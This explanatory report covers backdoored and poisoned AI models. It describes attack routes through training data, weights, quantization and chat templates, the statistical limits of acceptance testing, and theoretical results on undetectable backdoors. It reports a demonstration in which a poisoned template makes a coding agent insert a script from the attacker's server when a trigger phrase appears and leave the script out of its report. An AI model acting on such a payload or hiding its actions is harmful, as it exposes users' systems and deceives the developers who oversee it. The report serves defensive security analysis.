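# Backdoored and poisoned AI models: what security testing can rule out, and why approved models still need containment

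## What a backdoored model is, and how models are approved for use

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour, chosen by an attacker, that appears only under a particular condition. Otherwise, the model works as its users expect. The condition is called the trigger, and it may be a phrase, a date, a topic or some state of the system around the model. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload. One common way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, which means adding chosen examples to the model's training data.

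Modern study of the problem started with *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a US street sign classifier to label stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed limit signs. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, so a customer who checked accuracy would have had no reason to reject it. The backdoor also survived when the researchers retrained the network on Swedish signs, and the network still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

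### The conditional form

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model as one that follows a rule with two branches. Write x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger. The probability that the model produces y is then

p(y | x) = p_A(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_B(y | x) otherwise

Policy B is the normal behaviour that customers see, and policy A is the attacker's. In this version, the trigger is in the text of the input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) also lets the trigger depend on retrieved documents, tool descriptions, stored memory, and the harness, which is the software that prepares the model's context and carries out the actions specified in its output. A trigger could then be the name of a connector, a particular set of permissions, or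 something that builds up over several turns of conversation. A tester who types questions into a chat window may never produce such a condition.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of ordinary inputs on which it appears. An attacker wants the first near 1 and the second near 0. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) came close to both in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, where they backdoored a range of open models to insert an attacker's web address into answers. The address appeared in about 90% of answers on average when the question included the phrase "include references if relevant", and never appeared without it. A tester who neither knows the trigger nor happens to use it can measure only the false trigger rate.

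### What a firm downloads

Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight coding model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, from a public hub such as Hugging Face. The firm runs 10,000 acceptance tests and approves the model. It then lets the model read its repositories, run commands and propose code changes, at one million calls a day. The model therefore receives 100 times as many inputs in a day of use as it did in testing.

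The firm's "model" is a bundle of components called the model artifact. The central component is the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the neural network turns inputs into outputs. The bundle also includes a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the network processes, a configuration, and a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the format the model learned in training. It may also include adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a base model) and code that loads everything into memory. An attacker can tamper with any of these components or, earlier, with the training data.

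| Where | What an attacker can do there |
|---|---|
| Training data | Publish poisoned web pages that a developer later collects, or slip examples into a smaller dataset used for specialising the model |
| Weights | Train the backdoor in, or set some of the numbers by hand, and upload the result |
| Adapter | Offer a useful specialisation that brings the backdoor along with it |
| Format conversion | Publish weights that turn malicious only once somebody compresses them |
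| Chat template | Add lines that insert a hidden instruction when the trigger appears |
| Loading code | Include ordinary malware that runs when somebody opens the file |

The supplier need not be dishonest. Bullwinkel and colleagues count among the routes a well-meaning developer who trains on poisoned data without knowing it.

Format conversion is probably the least obvious entry in the table. Developers tend to release weights at full precision, and volunteers then quantize them, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Because quantization rounds numbers, many slightly different full-precision models become nearly the same compressed one. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave. For most of its weights, the attacker then calculates a range, from the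 weight's actual value to its rounded value, within which the weight can change with little risk of altering the compressed model. Finally, the attacker retrains the model to behave well while keeping each weight inside its range, and publishes that version, which looks harmless. When an unsuspecting volunteer quantizes it, the bad behaviour returns.

The attack worked on three language models and nine varieties of GGUF, a popular single-file format for quantized models. One of the hidden behaviours was writing insecure code. Converting the model triggers the behaviour, and no special input is needed afterwards. Testing can therefore reveal it only if the firm tests the converted file it deploys, rather than the original model.

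The chat template is a small program that runs on every call before the network processes anything, though many users think it only formats text. It is usually written in a templating language called Jinja2. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes it as part of the tokenizer; in a GGUF file, it is stored in the metadata next to the weights. Fogel and colleagues modified a template by adding fewer than ten lines, without changing the weights. If the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase, the modified template puts the attacker's instruction at the start of the system prompt, the part of the input that models learn to treat as authoritative. Otherwise, its output is identical to that of the clean template.

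One of their demonstrations closely resembles the example of the firm. They poisoned the template of CodeScout-14B, a coding model, and ran the model in OpenHands, an open-source platform for software engineering agents. The trigger was "make it production ready", a phrase a developer might well type. In five trials without the phrase, the agent built web applications in which the researchers found nothing wrong. In the five trials with it, the agent did the requested clean-up but also inserted a script that loads from the attacker's server. It told the developer about the clean-up but didn't mention the script.

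A poisoned template is a backdoor in the artifact but not in the weights. This makes it easier to inspect, because a person can read an entire template but not billions of weights.

### What people confuse with a backdoor in the weights

If the firm finds in its logs that the coding model sent a password to an outside server, several quite different faults could be the cause, as Matsuoka points out. Each requires different evidence and a different repair.

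The simplest attack is to hide ordinary malware in a model file. This is possible because some file formats, including Python's pickle, can execute code when loaded. Security researchers keep finding such files on public hubs. The malware does its damage without the neural network producing any output. It is easier to catch than a learned backdoor because conventional tools for checking software work on it.

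In prompt injection, an attacker writes an instruction into something the model will process, such as a comment in a repository, and a model that nobody has tampered with follows it. The malicious policy comes from outside the model at run time and normally disappears with the context. A weight backdoor puts the policy in the model itself, so the outside text only needs to contain the trigger, which can look harmless.

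Poisoned memory is an intermediate case. Agents keep notes from earlier sessions and search collections of documents. If an attacker gets a conditional instruction into either, it can stay dormant, survive a restart, and take effect when its condition is met. Matsuoka accepts the term "contextual backdoor" for this, as long as the writer states where it is. The location determines the repair, because replacing either the model's weights or the document store does not remove an attack stored in the other.

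Models that nobody has tampered with also have accidental weaknesses. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a large literature on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a model misclassifies them. Recent methods can find them in fewer than 1,000 queries without access to the model's internals. In one experiment, researchers defeated a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. This looks like the BadNets attack, but a BadNets attacker picks a sticker and trains the network to respond to it, while these researchers designed stickers to exploit weaknesses the network already had. Gu and colleagues call such inputs bugs in non-malicious models.

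Coding and office agents have bugs of this kind too. In a benchmark that Fogel and colleagues used, GPT-OSS-20B chose an attacker's planted tool in 17.2% of episodes under benign conditions, probably because the tool's description sounded plausible. An odd result in the firm's tests is a reason to investigate, but does not by itself show that anybody tampered with the model.

### How the firm approves the model

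Security QA covers all the checks the firm makes before it approves the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries recommend several of them in their advice on AI supply chains. A careful firm would make roughly the following checks.

To approve a model, a firm first asks who trained it, on what data, and who converted it into the file on offer. The firm then checks the file's hash or digital signature, which shows whether the file differs from the one the publisher released. This check can expose changes made after release but not before it, because a publisher who signs poisoned weights still produces a valid signature. GGUF files often lack even this safeguard, because people redistribute them without signatures or records of how the files were built, as Fogel and colleagues found.

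The next step is file scanning, which mainly checks the loading code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises choosing formats that hold weights and cannot execute code, which removes much of the problem with little effort. Hugging Face also scans each upload for known malware, files that run code as they load, suspicious features of the model format and vulnerabilities in binary code. Fogel and colleagues put several models with poisoned templates through these scans and got no warnings. They do not consider the scanners faulty, since each one addresses the threat it was designed for. A template is plain text made of ordinary conditional statements, and none of the scans examines what those statements do to the prompt.

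The firm can close part of that gap itself by extracting the template and comparing it line by line with the one the original developer published. An inserted block will stand out. This takes little effort and works well for a firm that uses the template unchanged. But many organisations have good reasons to edit templates, such as adding their own safety instructions, and the comparison flags those edits too. Asking another language model to judge the template has so far been less effective. In the tests reported in *BadTemplate*, that approach caught only a small fraction of the malicious templates.

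The next stage after checking the files is to test the model's behaviour, using the 10,000 acceptance tests and public benchmarks of coding skill. In Gu and colleagues' formulation, the user accepts the model if its accuracy on a private set of examples is at least some target a*. This test exposes poor models and clumsy tampering. For example, an earlier attack poisoned 10% of the training data and made a model misclassify one category 99% of the time. That model would probably fail, because its errors show up on ordinary examples. A model whose backdoor has a low false trigger rate passes, and the attacker can arrange this without seeing the private examples.

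In adversarial testing, testers try to provoke bad behaviour by planting instructions in a repository, asking for dangerous commands, or trying phrases and dates that an attacker might have picked as triggers. They can learn a good deal about how vulnerable the model is to prompt injection. They will find a backdoor if someone guesses the trigger or something close enough to it. It helps to test the model in the harness the firm will use, with the same tools connected, because some triggers depend on those tools.

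Backdoor scanning is the last technical stage and the only one that looks for a backdoor in the weights themselves. A backdoor scanner examines a model and reports whether it seems to contain a backdoor. Some scanners have only black-box access, so they can query the model and look at its answers. Others have white-box access and can also use its weights and internal activity. Some compare the suspect model with a reference model, a related model believed to be clean. A common technique, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that activates the backdoor. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built needs the model's files but no advance knowledge of the trigger or payload. Because models tend to memorise poisoned examples, the scanner prompts the model to repeat what it memorised, then searches the output for strings that change the model's internal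 activity in characteristic ways.

If the model passes, the firm records it in a registry of approved versions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises testing each new version before approval and repeating tests throughout the model's life. "Version" ought to mean the whole artifact. A new quantization makes a new version, and so does a new template or adapter, even when the base weights are identical. The risk that remains after a model has passed every check is called the residual risk.

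### Containment

Containment means limits, enforced outside the model, on what it can reach, change or send, regardless of what it outputs. For the coding model, these might include a sandbox (an isolated workspace where its commands run), credentials that give access only to the task's repository, and a separate program that allows or refuses each action. The firm can set these limits without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. They must be enforced outside the model because a list of permissions that the model interprets is just more input, which Matsuoka does not count as independent control.

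## What a finite number of clean tests can prove

### The rule of three

Suppose that the coding model passes all 10,000 of the firm's acceptance tests. Let p be the probability that the model fails any one test, and assume that the tests are independent. The probability of passing one test is 1 − p, so the probability of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

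(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication and might be tempted to report its rate as zero.

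For the firm, 3/n is 0.0003, or up to 300 failures a day at one million calls a day. The true number may be zero, but a clean run is weak evidence against rates somewhat below this ceiling. A model that fails once in 10,000 calls has a 37% chance of passing every test, and it would then fail about 100 times a day. The firm would need three million clean tests to lower the ceiling to one failure a day.

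The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure, under which a model with a failure rate above the ceiling would fail at least one test at least 95% of the time. Raising the confidence level to 99% increases the numerator from 3 to 4.6 and the ceiling to 460 failures a day.

The ceiling also depends on how many of the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tests are really 100 tasks in 100 wordings each, and the model treats every wording of a task alike, the firm has only 100 independent tests. The ceiling is then 3%, or 30,000 failures a day. Graders can also easily miss some failures, such as subtly insecure code. If they notice only half of the bad outputs, the ceiling doubles.

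### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear plants long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate, that limit corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

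Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs whose failure rates had fallen steadily as programmers removed bugs, and projected the trend forward. Even for the most favourable program, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take about 45,000 years.

A coding model doesn't need the reliability of a flight computer, but the same reasoning is uncomfortable at lower levels too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the system survives a further time t is

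t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. If we count calls instead of hours, the firm's clean tests give the model an even chance of handling its next 10,000 calls without failure, and those calls arrive in about 14 minutes. The model has a 1% chance of getting through its first day without failure.

An observer who has good reasons for confidence before the test will get a higher reliability estimate, but most of the final confidence will come from those reasons. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants to claim a median time to failure 1,000 times longer than the test must practically believe that figure before the test begins.

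The supplier's record can give only limited support for such a belief. Under a similar assumption of initial ignorance, the probability that the next attempt succeeds after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten good releases from one publisher would therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh is bad. This calculation assumes the releases are alike, which Littlewood and Strigini consider optimistic.

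Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid. But cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging outputs mattered more. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone has the money and time to collect. The same is true for language models. Running three million prompts takes money and time, but a firm can do it.

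### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

The rule of three treats each test as a pass or a fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same tests by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. Because a language model usually samples its answers, a query that got a harmless answer once might get a harmful one on the thousandth try.

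They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores in the test set. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, the extreme end of many distributions roughly follows a straight line:

log(1/n) = a Q(n) + b

Fitting a line to the ten highest scores and extending it gives an estimate of the worst query's score in a much larger set, even if no query in the test set has failed.

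Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their wider tests of worst-query forecasts, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that modelled the whole distribution.

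Going from 900 queries to 90,000 is a hundredfold increase, the same as going from the firm's tests to one day of use. The firm could therefore learn much more from this method than from the rule of three about ordinary misbehaviour, such as an occasional destructive command. But a year of use contains 36,500 times as many inputs as the test set, and the experiments covered a factor of at most 1,000.

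### Random faults and chosen triggers

All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini required test cases to be statistically representative of the inputs in operation, and knew of no way to use a reliability figure from one environment to predict reliability in another. Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same distribution. They did not study differences between the two, and warned that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

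For accidental faults, the assumption is often reasonable. A bug doesn't affect which inputs arrive, so a random sample of use will trigger it about as often as real use does. But whoever planted a backdoor may also be able to send the input that triggers it. If q is the share of tests that contain the trigger and s is the attack success rate, then the failure rate in testing is q × s, leaving aside false triggers. When q is zero, the model passes every test, even if s is 1. The ceiling of 0.0003 is still correct for inputs like the tests, but it puts no limit on s.

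A trigger phrase might turn up in only one ordinary input in a billion. The chance that any of the 10,000 tests contains it would then be 1 in 100,000. In normal use, the firm would encounter it about once every three years. But if the model reads public bug reports, the attacker can file one that contains the phrase and activate the payload the same day. The number of failures per day is then a poor measure of the harm, because an attacker who wants a password needs to succeed only once.

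*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem at a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on a random sample of applications, which is easy but reveals nothing about inputs that are rare in the sample. The company can then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them how to change a few insignificant digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

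Forecasting doesn't close this gap. Jones and colleagues don't discuss backdoors, but the limitation follows from how their method works. If the payload has almost no chance of appearing without the trigger, the ten highest scores come from queries unrelated to the backdoor, and the line fitted to them describes only the model's ordinary misbehaviour. The method could detect a badly made backdoor that makes the payload slightly more likely on inputs resembling the trigger, but only if the tester knew which payload to measure.

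Representative tests make an attack harder if the attacker cannot send inputs later and must rely on the firm's own developers to supply the trigger. "Make it production ready", the phrase that Fogel and colleagues used against a coding agent, is one such trigger. Suppose one in 2,000 of the developers' requests contains it. If the firm draws its 10,000 tests at random from real requests, about five will contain the phrase, and the chance that none does is below 1%. The firm would still have to notice the payload, but these odds are a good reason to take tests from its own logs instead of a public benchmark. An attacker who wants to avoid such tests must choose a rarer trigger, and then needs a way to deliver it.

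### Counting the possible triggers

The firm might also try to guess the trigger. If the model's tokenizer has 32,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 32,000ⁿ possible strings of n tokens. The times below assume a million tests a second, about 86,000 times the rate at which the firm's model receives calls.

| Length of trigger | Possible strings | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 32,000 | 0.03 seconds |
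| 2 tokens | 1.0 × 10^9 | 17 minutes |
| 3 tokens | 3.3 × 10^13 | 1 year |
| 4 tokens | 1.0 × 10^18 | 33,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.4 × 10^22 | 1.1 billion years |

So a tester with enough computing power could rule out very short triggers, at least in the contexts tested, but trying every string one by one is already infeasible at five tokens.

Triggers that aren't fixed strings need different tests. Dates are the easiest to test because there are so few of them. A tester can put every date in a ten-year period, about 3,650 in all, into the prompt. But this works only if the backdoor responds to a stated date. A backdoor could also respond to news of a future event, which a tester can't know in advance.

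Combinations of tools and permissions multiply faster. If a firm can switch 20 connectors on or off separately, there are more than a million possible combinations, before counting the permissions each connector might have. Conversations allow even more combinations. With a list of 200 prompts, a tester can build 3.2 × 10^11 different five-turn conversations. Running a million a day would take almost 900 years and still cover only those 200 prompts.

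Matsuoka considers exhaustive black-box testing especially difficult for these last two kinds of trigger, and for triggers that depend on political or organisational context or on tool output, because the number of possible combinations grows rapidly.

### Searching without trying everything

The billion-year figure holds only if the searcher learns nothing from a wrong guess, which may be false. If the payload becomes measurably more likely whenever one token of the trigger is in the right place, the searcher can find the first token, keep it, and move on to the second. Finding all five tokens then takes at most 5 × 32,000, or 160,000, tests, which is less than four hours of the firm's normal traffic.

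Search is easier if near-misses, such as misspellings and paraphrases of the trigger, also set off the payload. If a million such strings are scattered evenly among the possibilities, blind search becomes about a million times faster, but it still takes roughly a thousand years at a million tests a second. Near-misses help more when they cluster around the trigger, because finding one then shows where to look next. The model may also reveal the trigger by repeating memorised training examples, the weakness that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner exploits.

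The size of the search space is therefore an argument only against blind guessing. A guided search can be fast, but its success depends on how much information the backdoor leaks and whether the search covers the right kind of input. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can miss a behaviour when it searches the wrong attack surface or gets stuck before reaching the best answer. For example, a program that searches text strings will not find a trigger that consists of a set of permissions.

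In some experiments by Hubinger and colleagues that Matsuoka reviews, adversarial training made inputs that nearly matched the trigger less likely to set off the unsafe behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can backdoor a classifier so that no feasible number of queries would reveal even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

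## Mathematical results on undetectable backdoors

To prove this, Goldwasser and colleagues had to define backdoors and detection exactly. They worked with classifiers that take a list of numbers and output yes or no, which are far simpler than the firm's coding model. Other researchers have since extended some of their results and found ways around others.

### What "undetectable" means

In their definition, an attack consists of two procedures, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor trains a classifier h̃ and also produces a secret key k. Activate uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer. With the two answers written as 1 and −1,

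h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), where x′ = Activate(x, k)

Whoever holds the key can therefore change the answer on any input. A fixed trigger phrase gives an attacker much less control.

Now suppose that a customer receives either h̃ or an honestly trained classifier h, and runs a test A that outputs 1 when it indicates a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in polynomial time, the difference

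|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

is negligible. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a size parameter that the attacker sets, much as the designer of a cipher sets the length of its keys. Negligible means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power. A scanner can still raise alarms about such a backdoor, but it will raise them just as often about clean models.

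A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it by querying the classifier alone, and white-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it even by reading the weights.

### A digital signature as the trigger

The black-box result uses digital signatures, which publishers also use to sign model files. A signer has a private signing key and a public verification key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but nobody without the private key can feasibly forge one, even after seeing many signed messages.

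The attacker starts with any finished classifier h and treats each input as a message m followed by some digits z that hardly matter, such as the last digits of a requested loan amount. Alongside the classifier, the attacker adds a small circuit that checks whether z is a valid signature of m:

h̃(m, z) = the attacker's chosen answer, if z is a valid signature of m

h̃(m, z) = h(m, z) otherwise

To activate the backdoor, the attacker replaces z with a signature of m.

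The two classifiers can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so anyone who finds an input on which they differ without using the private key has forged a signature. The result therefore holds as long as forgery is infeasible. It is enough to assume that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

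Reading the weights doesn't help anyone find a triggering input, because the model contains only the public key. It may help them notice the signature-checking circuit, which Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide. An inspector could then know that a model has a backdoor and still be unable to trigger it. The researchers also showed that, with certain signature schemes, the circuit fits into a network four layers deep, so adding it to a deeper network doesn't increase the depth.

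This backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who has collected many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one. A firm that blocks every triggered input in its logs is still not protected against new ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a customer can't always remove the backdoor by training the model further. An attacker can convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer and identical outputs, whose gradient is zero for every possible training objective. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so it never changes the converted network. A customer would probably get suspicious of a model that fine-tuning couldn't change at all. But most natural versions of the signature check already resist gradient descent, so an attacker may not need to convert the whole network.

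### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box result covers a narrower set of models. In the random Fourier features method, a network has one hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator and never change. Training adjusts only the output weights w:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The attacker runs this method faithfully on the customer's data and corrupts only the random draw of the vectors gᵢ. The corrupted vectors look like ordinary Gaussian noise but have a hidden regularity in one secret direction. In effect, adding the key k to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer flips regardless of which output weights the training produced.

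To detect this backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish plain Gaussian noise from noise with the hidden regularity. That is as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which also underlie encryption meant to resist quantum computers. If those problems are hard, no efficient test works, even for a customer who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers the attacker used. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker can alter only about d^ε of the d numbers in the input, for any positive ε they choose. With a million numbers and ε = ⅓, that is about 100.

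Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Its security depends on a different assumption, that a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard to find.

With these backdoors, anyone who sees an input before and after activation can recover the key by subtracting one from the other, because x′ = x + k. The signature construction avoids this weakness.

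The larger limitation is the type of network. Developers of language models also start from random weights, but they then train all the layers by gradient descent. Nobody has shown that a backdoor in the starting weights would survive this training, and Goldwasser and colleagues present their construction as a proof of concept.

The result still undermines two kinds of assurance. The first is a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The attacker here did exactly that, so the customer would also have to control the randomness, for example by supplying the random numbers. Even this helps only a customer who specifies the training and rents the computing power, not one who downloads a finished model. The second is a certificate of robustness, which guarantees that no small change to an input will produce a wrong answer. Any efficient procedure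 that certified the honest classifier would also certify the backdoored version, even though some small change to any input flips the backdoored version's answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. Their theorems support this as a claim about what can be guaranteed. Scanning may still be useful, because an attacker who uses a cruder method than cryptography may leave traces that a scanner can find. The theorems don't indicate how many attackers would use cryptography.

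### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) presents a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, for any training method. The result relies on the assumption that suppliers routinely obfuscate their networks before release to protect trade secrets or private training data.

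Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. One backdoor construction uses a precise version called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two circuits of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated forms apart. In this construction, an honest supplier trains a network, converts it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. A dishonest supplier follows the same steps but adds a backdoor just before the obfuscation.

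The backdoor is an extra branch in the circuit that runs only if the input passes two checks. One is a signature check, which makes the backdoor non-replicable. The other uses a pseudorandom generator G, a program that stretches a short secret seed s into a string G(s) twice as long, which no efficient test can tell from a random string. The circuit contains a fixed string r, and an input passes this second check only if it contains a seed s with G(s) = r.

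The proof that the backdoor is undetectable starts with an honest circuit and adds the branch with a truly random r. If seeds are 128 bits long, there are 2¹²⁸ seeds but 2²⁵⁶ possible values of r, so the chance that any seed matches is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. The branch can therefore almost certainly never run, so the circuit still computes the same function, and obfuscation makes it indistinguishable from the honest one. The proof then replaces r with G(s) for a seed s that the attacker knows. The attacker can now trigger the branch, but detecting the replacement would require distinguishing G(s) from a random string.

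For a language model, the attacker has to hide the trigger in readable text. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker has a steganographic function, which can conceal a message inside ordinary-looking writing. The branch can then pass the prompt to a second, malicious language model.

The proof relies on one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Cryptographers built an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions in 2021, so the requirement is credible in theory. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical and leave open whether practical obfuscation methods could replace the ideal one. The result also depends on honest suppliers obfuscating their models. The firm in our example expects ordinary weights in a standard architecture, and an obfuscated circuit converted back into a network would look nothing like that.

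### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise the trigger when somebody sends it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
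3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that differs from f at x* and on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description. The trigger is chosen at random, which greatly favours the defender, since real attackers pick their own. If the attacker could pick the trigger, defence would be impossible, because nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one.

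Suppose first that the defender has unlimited computing power. Let d be the VC dimension of F, the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible combination. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The defender can be nearly certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The VC dimension also determines how many examples someone needs to learn a function in F, and in this sense defence is exactly as hard as learning.

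In the winning strategy, the defender uses the suspect function to label a small random sample of inputs, trains a new function on that sample, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. If the backdoor affects few inputs, the sample will probably miss all of them, and the new function will behave like the original function without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. Although a very rare trigger helps an attacker pass acceptance tests, it makes this defense more likely to work.

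That strategy takes exponential time. If the defender has only polynomial time, any class that is efficient to learn is also efficient to defend, but some classes are efficient to defend and not to learn. Christiano and colleagues constructed one, though it is artificial. They also found a natural class, small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, in which defence is faster than learning. The defender checks how many branchings the input passes through before it reaches an answer. An answer k branchings deep applies to only one in 2^k inputs, so a change that affects very few inputs has to sit deep in the tree, where random inputs rarely reach. The check takes as long as using the tree once. It remains an open question whether any natural class is efficient to defend but not to learn.

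Efficient defence is impossible for classes rich enough to contain obfuscated programs. Christiano and colleagues proved this for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, again assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Their attacker starts with an obfuscated circuit that uses a secret key to compute a random-looking function. The backdoored circuit contains an altered key that works everywhere except at the trigger input x*, plus a hard-coded wrong answer for x*. No efficient defender can tell the two circuits apart noticeably better than chance, even when given the full circuit and the trigger.

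Neural networks can implement any such circuit, so no efficient run-time detector can work for every possible network. This is a worst-case result, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though they find it more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also point out that a defender who knew the original secret key could easily spot the trigger. By analogy, records of how a supplier built a model may help a defender in ways the finished weights cannot.

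### What an attacker can install by poisoning

In all of these constructions, the attacker writes the model or controls its random numbers. An attacker who only slips examples into a training set has far less power, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that such an attacker cannot get the same kind of protection.

Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, so V(x) = 1 for triggers and 0 for everything else. In Kaneko's setting, V affects training only through the labels. The training set S contains m inputs drawn at random from a distribution, each with a label that depends on V. In practice, triggers are labeled with the malicious response and other inputs with a normal one. The attacker may choose the distribution, but the backdoor must later operate on the same one.

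Train(S) is the model that results, and B checks whether a model produces the payload on a given input. Now define

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

This procedure takes labelled examples of V and returns a function, h_S, that predicts V, so it is a learning algorithm, and installing the backdoor is equivalent to learning the rule V. h_S makes the same errors as the backdoor. If the backdoor has an attack success rate of 95% and a false trigger rate of 1%, then h_S recognises 95% of triggers and wrongly flags 1% of other inputs.

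A defender with m labelled examples from the same distribution can therefore run the same training and recover the rule as accurately as the attacker installed it. Poisoning cannot install a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, such as a signature check. Keeping a key secret doesn't change this, because a defender who has the whole artifact can see a key in the prompt or chat template, and a key that reaches the weights only through labels is part of what the model has to learn in training.

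Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models separated triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples but did not generalise to new ones. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for cryptographic security, so the test shows only what models fail to learn from ordinary fine-tuning. Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles or statistical patterns of words. The defenders' accuracy was within two percentage points of the attackers' each time.

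The examples are hard for the firm to get. The theorem assumes the defender has as many labelled observations as the attacker used, including triggers, but after 10,000 clean tests the firm has no triggers. Kaneko states that access to the weights does not supply them and that an attacker can make them scarce. The firm might get them from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident. In one set of experiments, Kaneko used trigger inversion to propose candidates. This worked well when the rule required one or two particular strings, but when it required ten at once, most runs failed to recover the rule within 10,000 examples.

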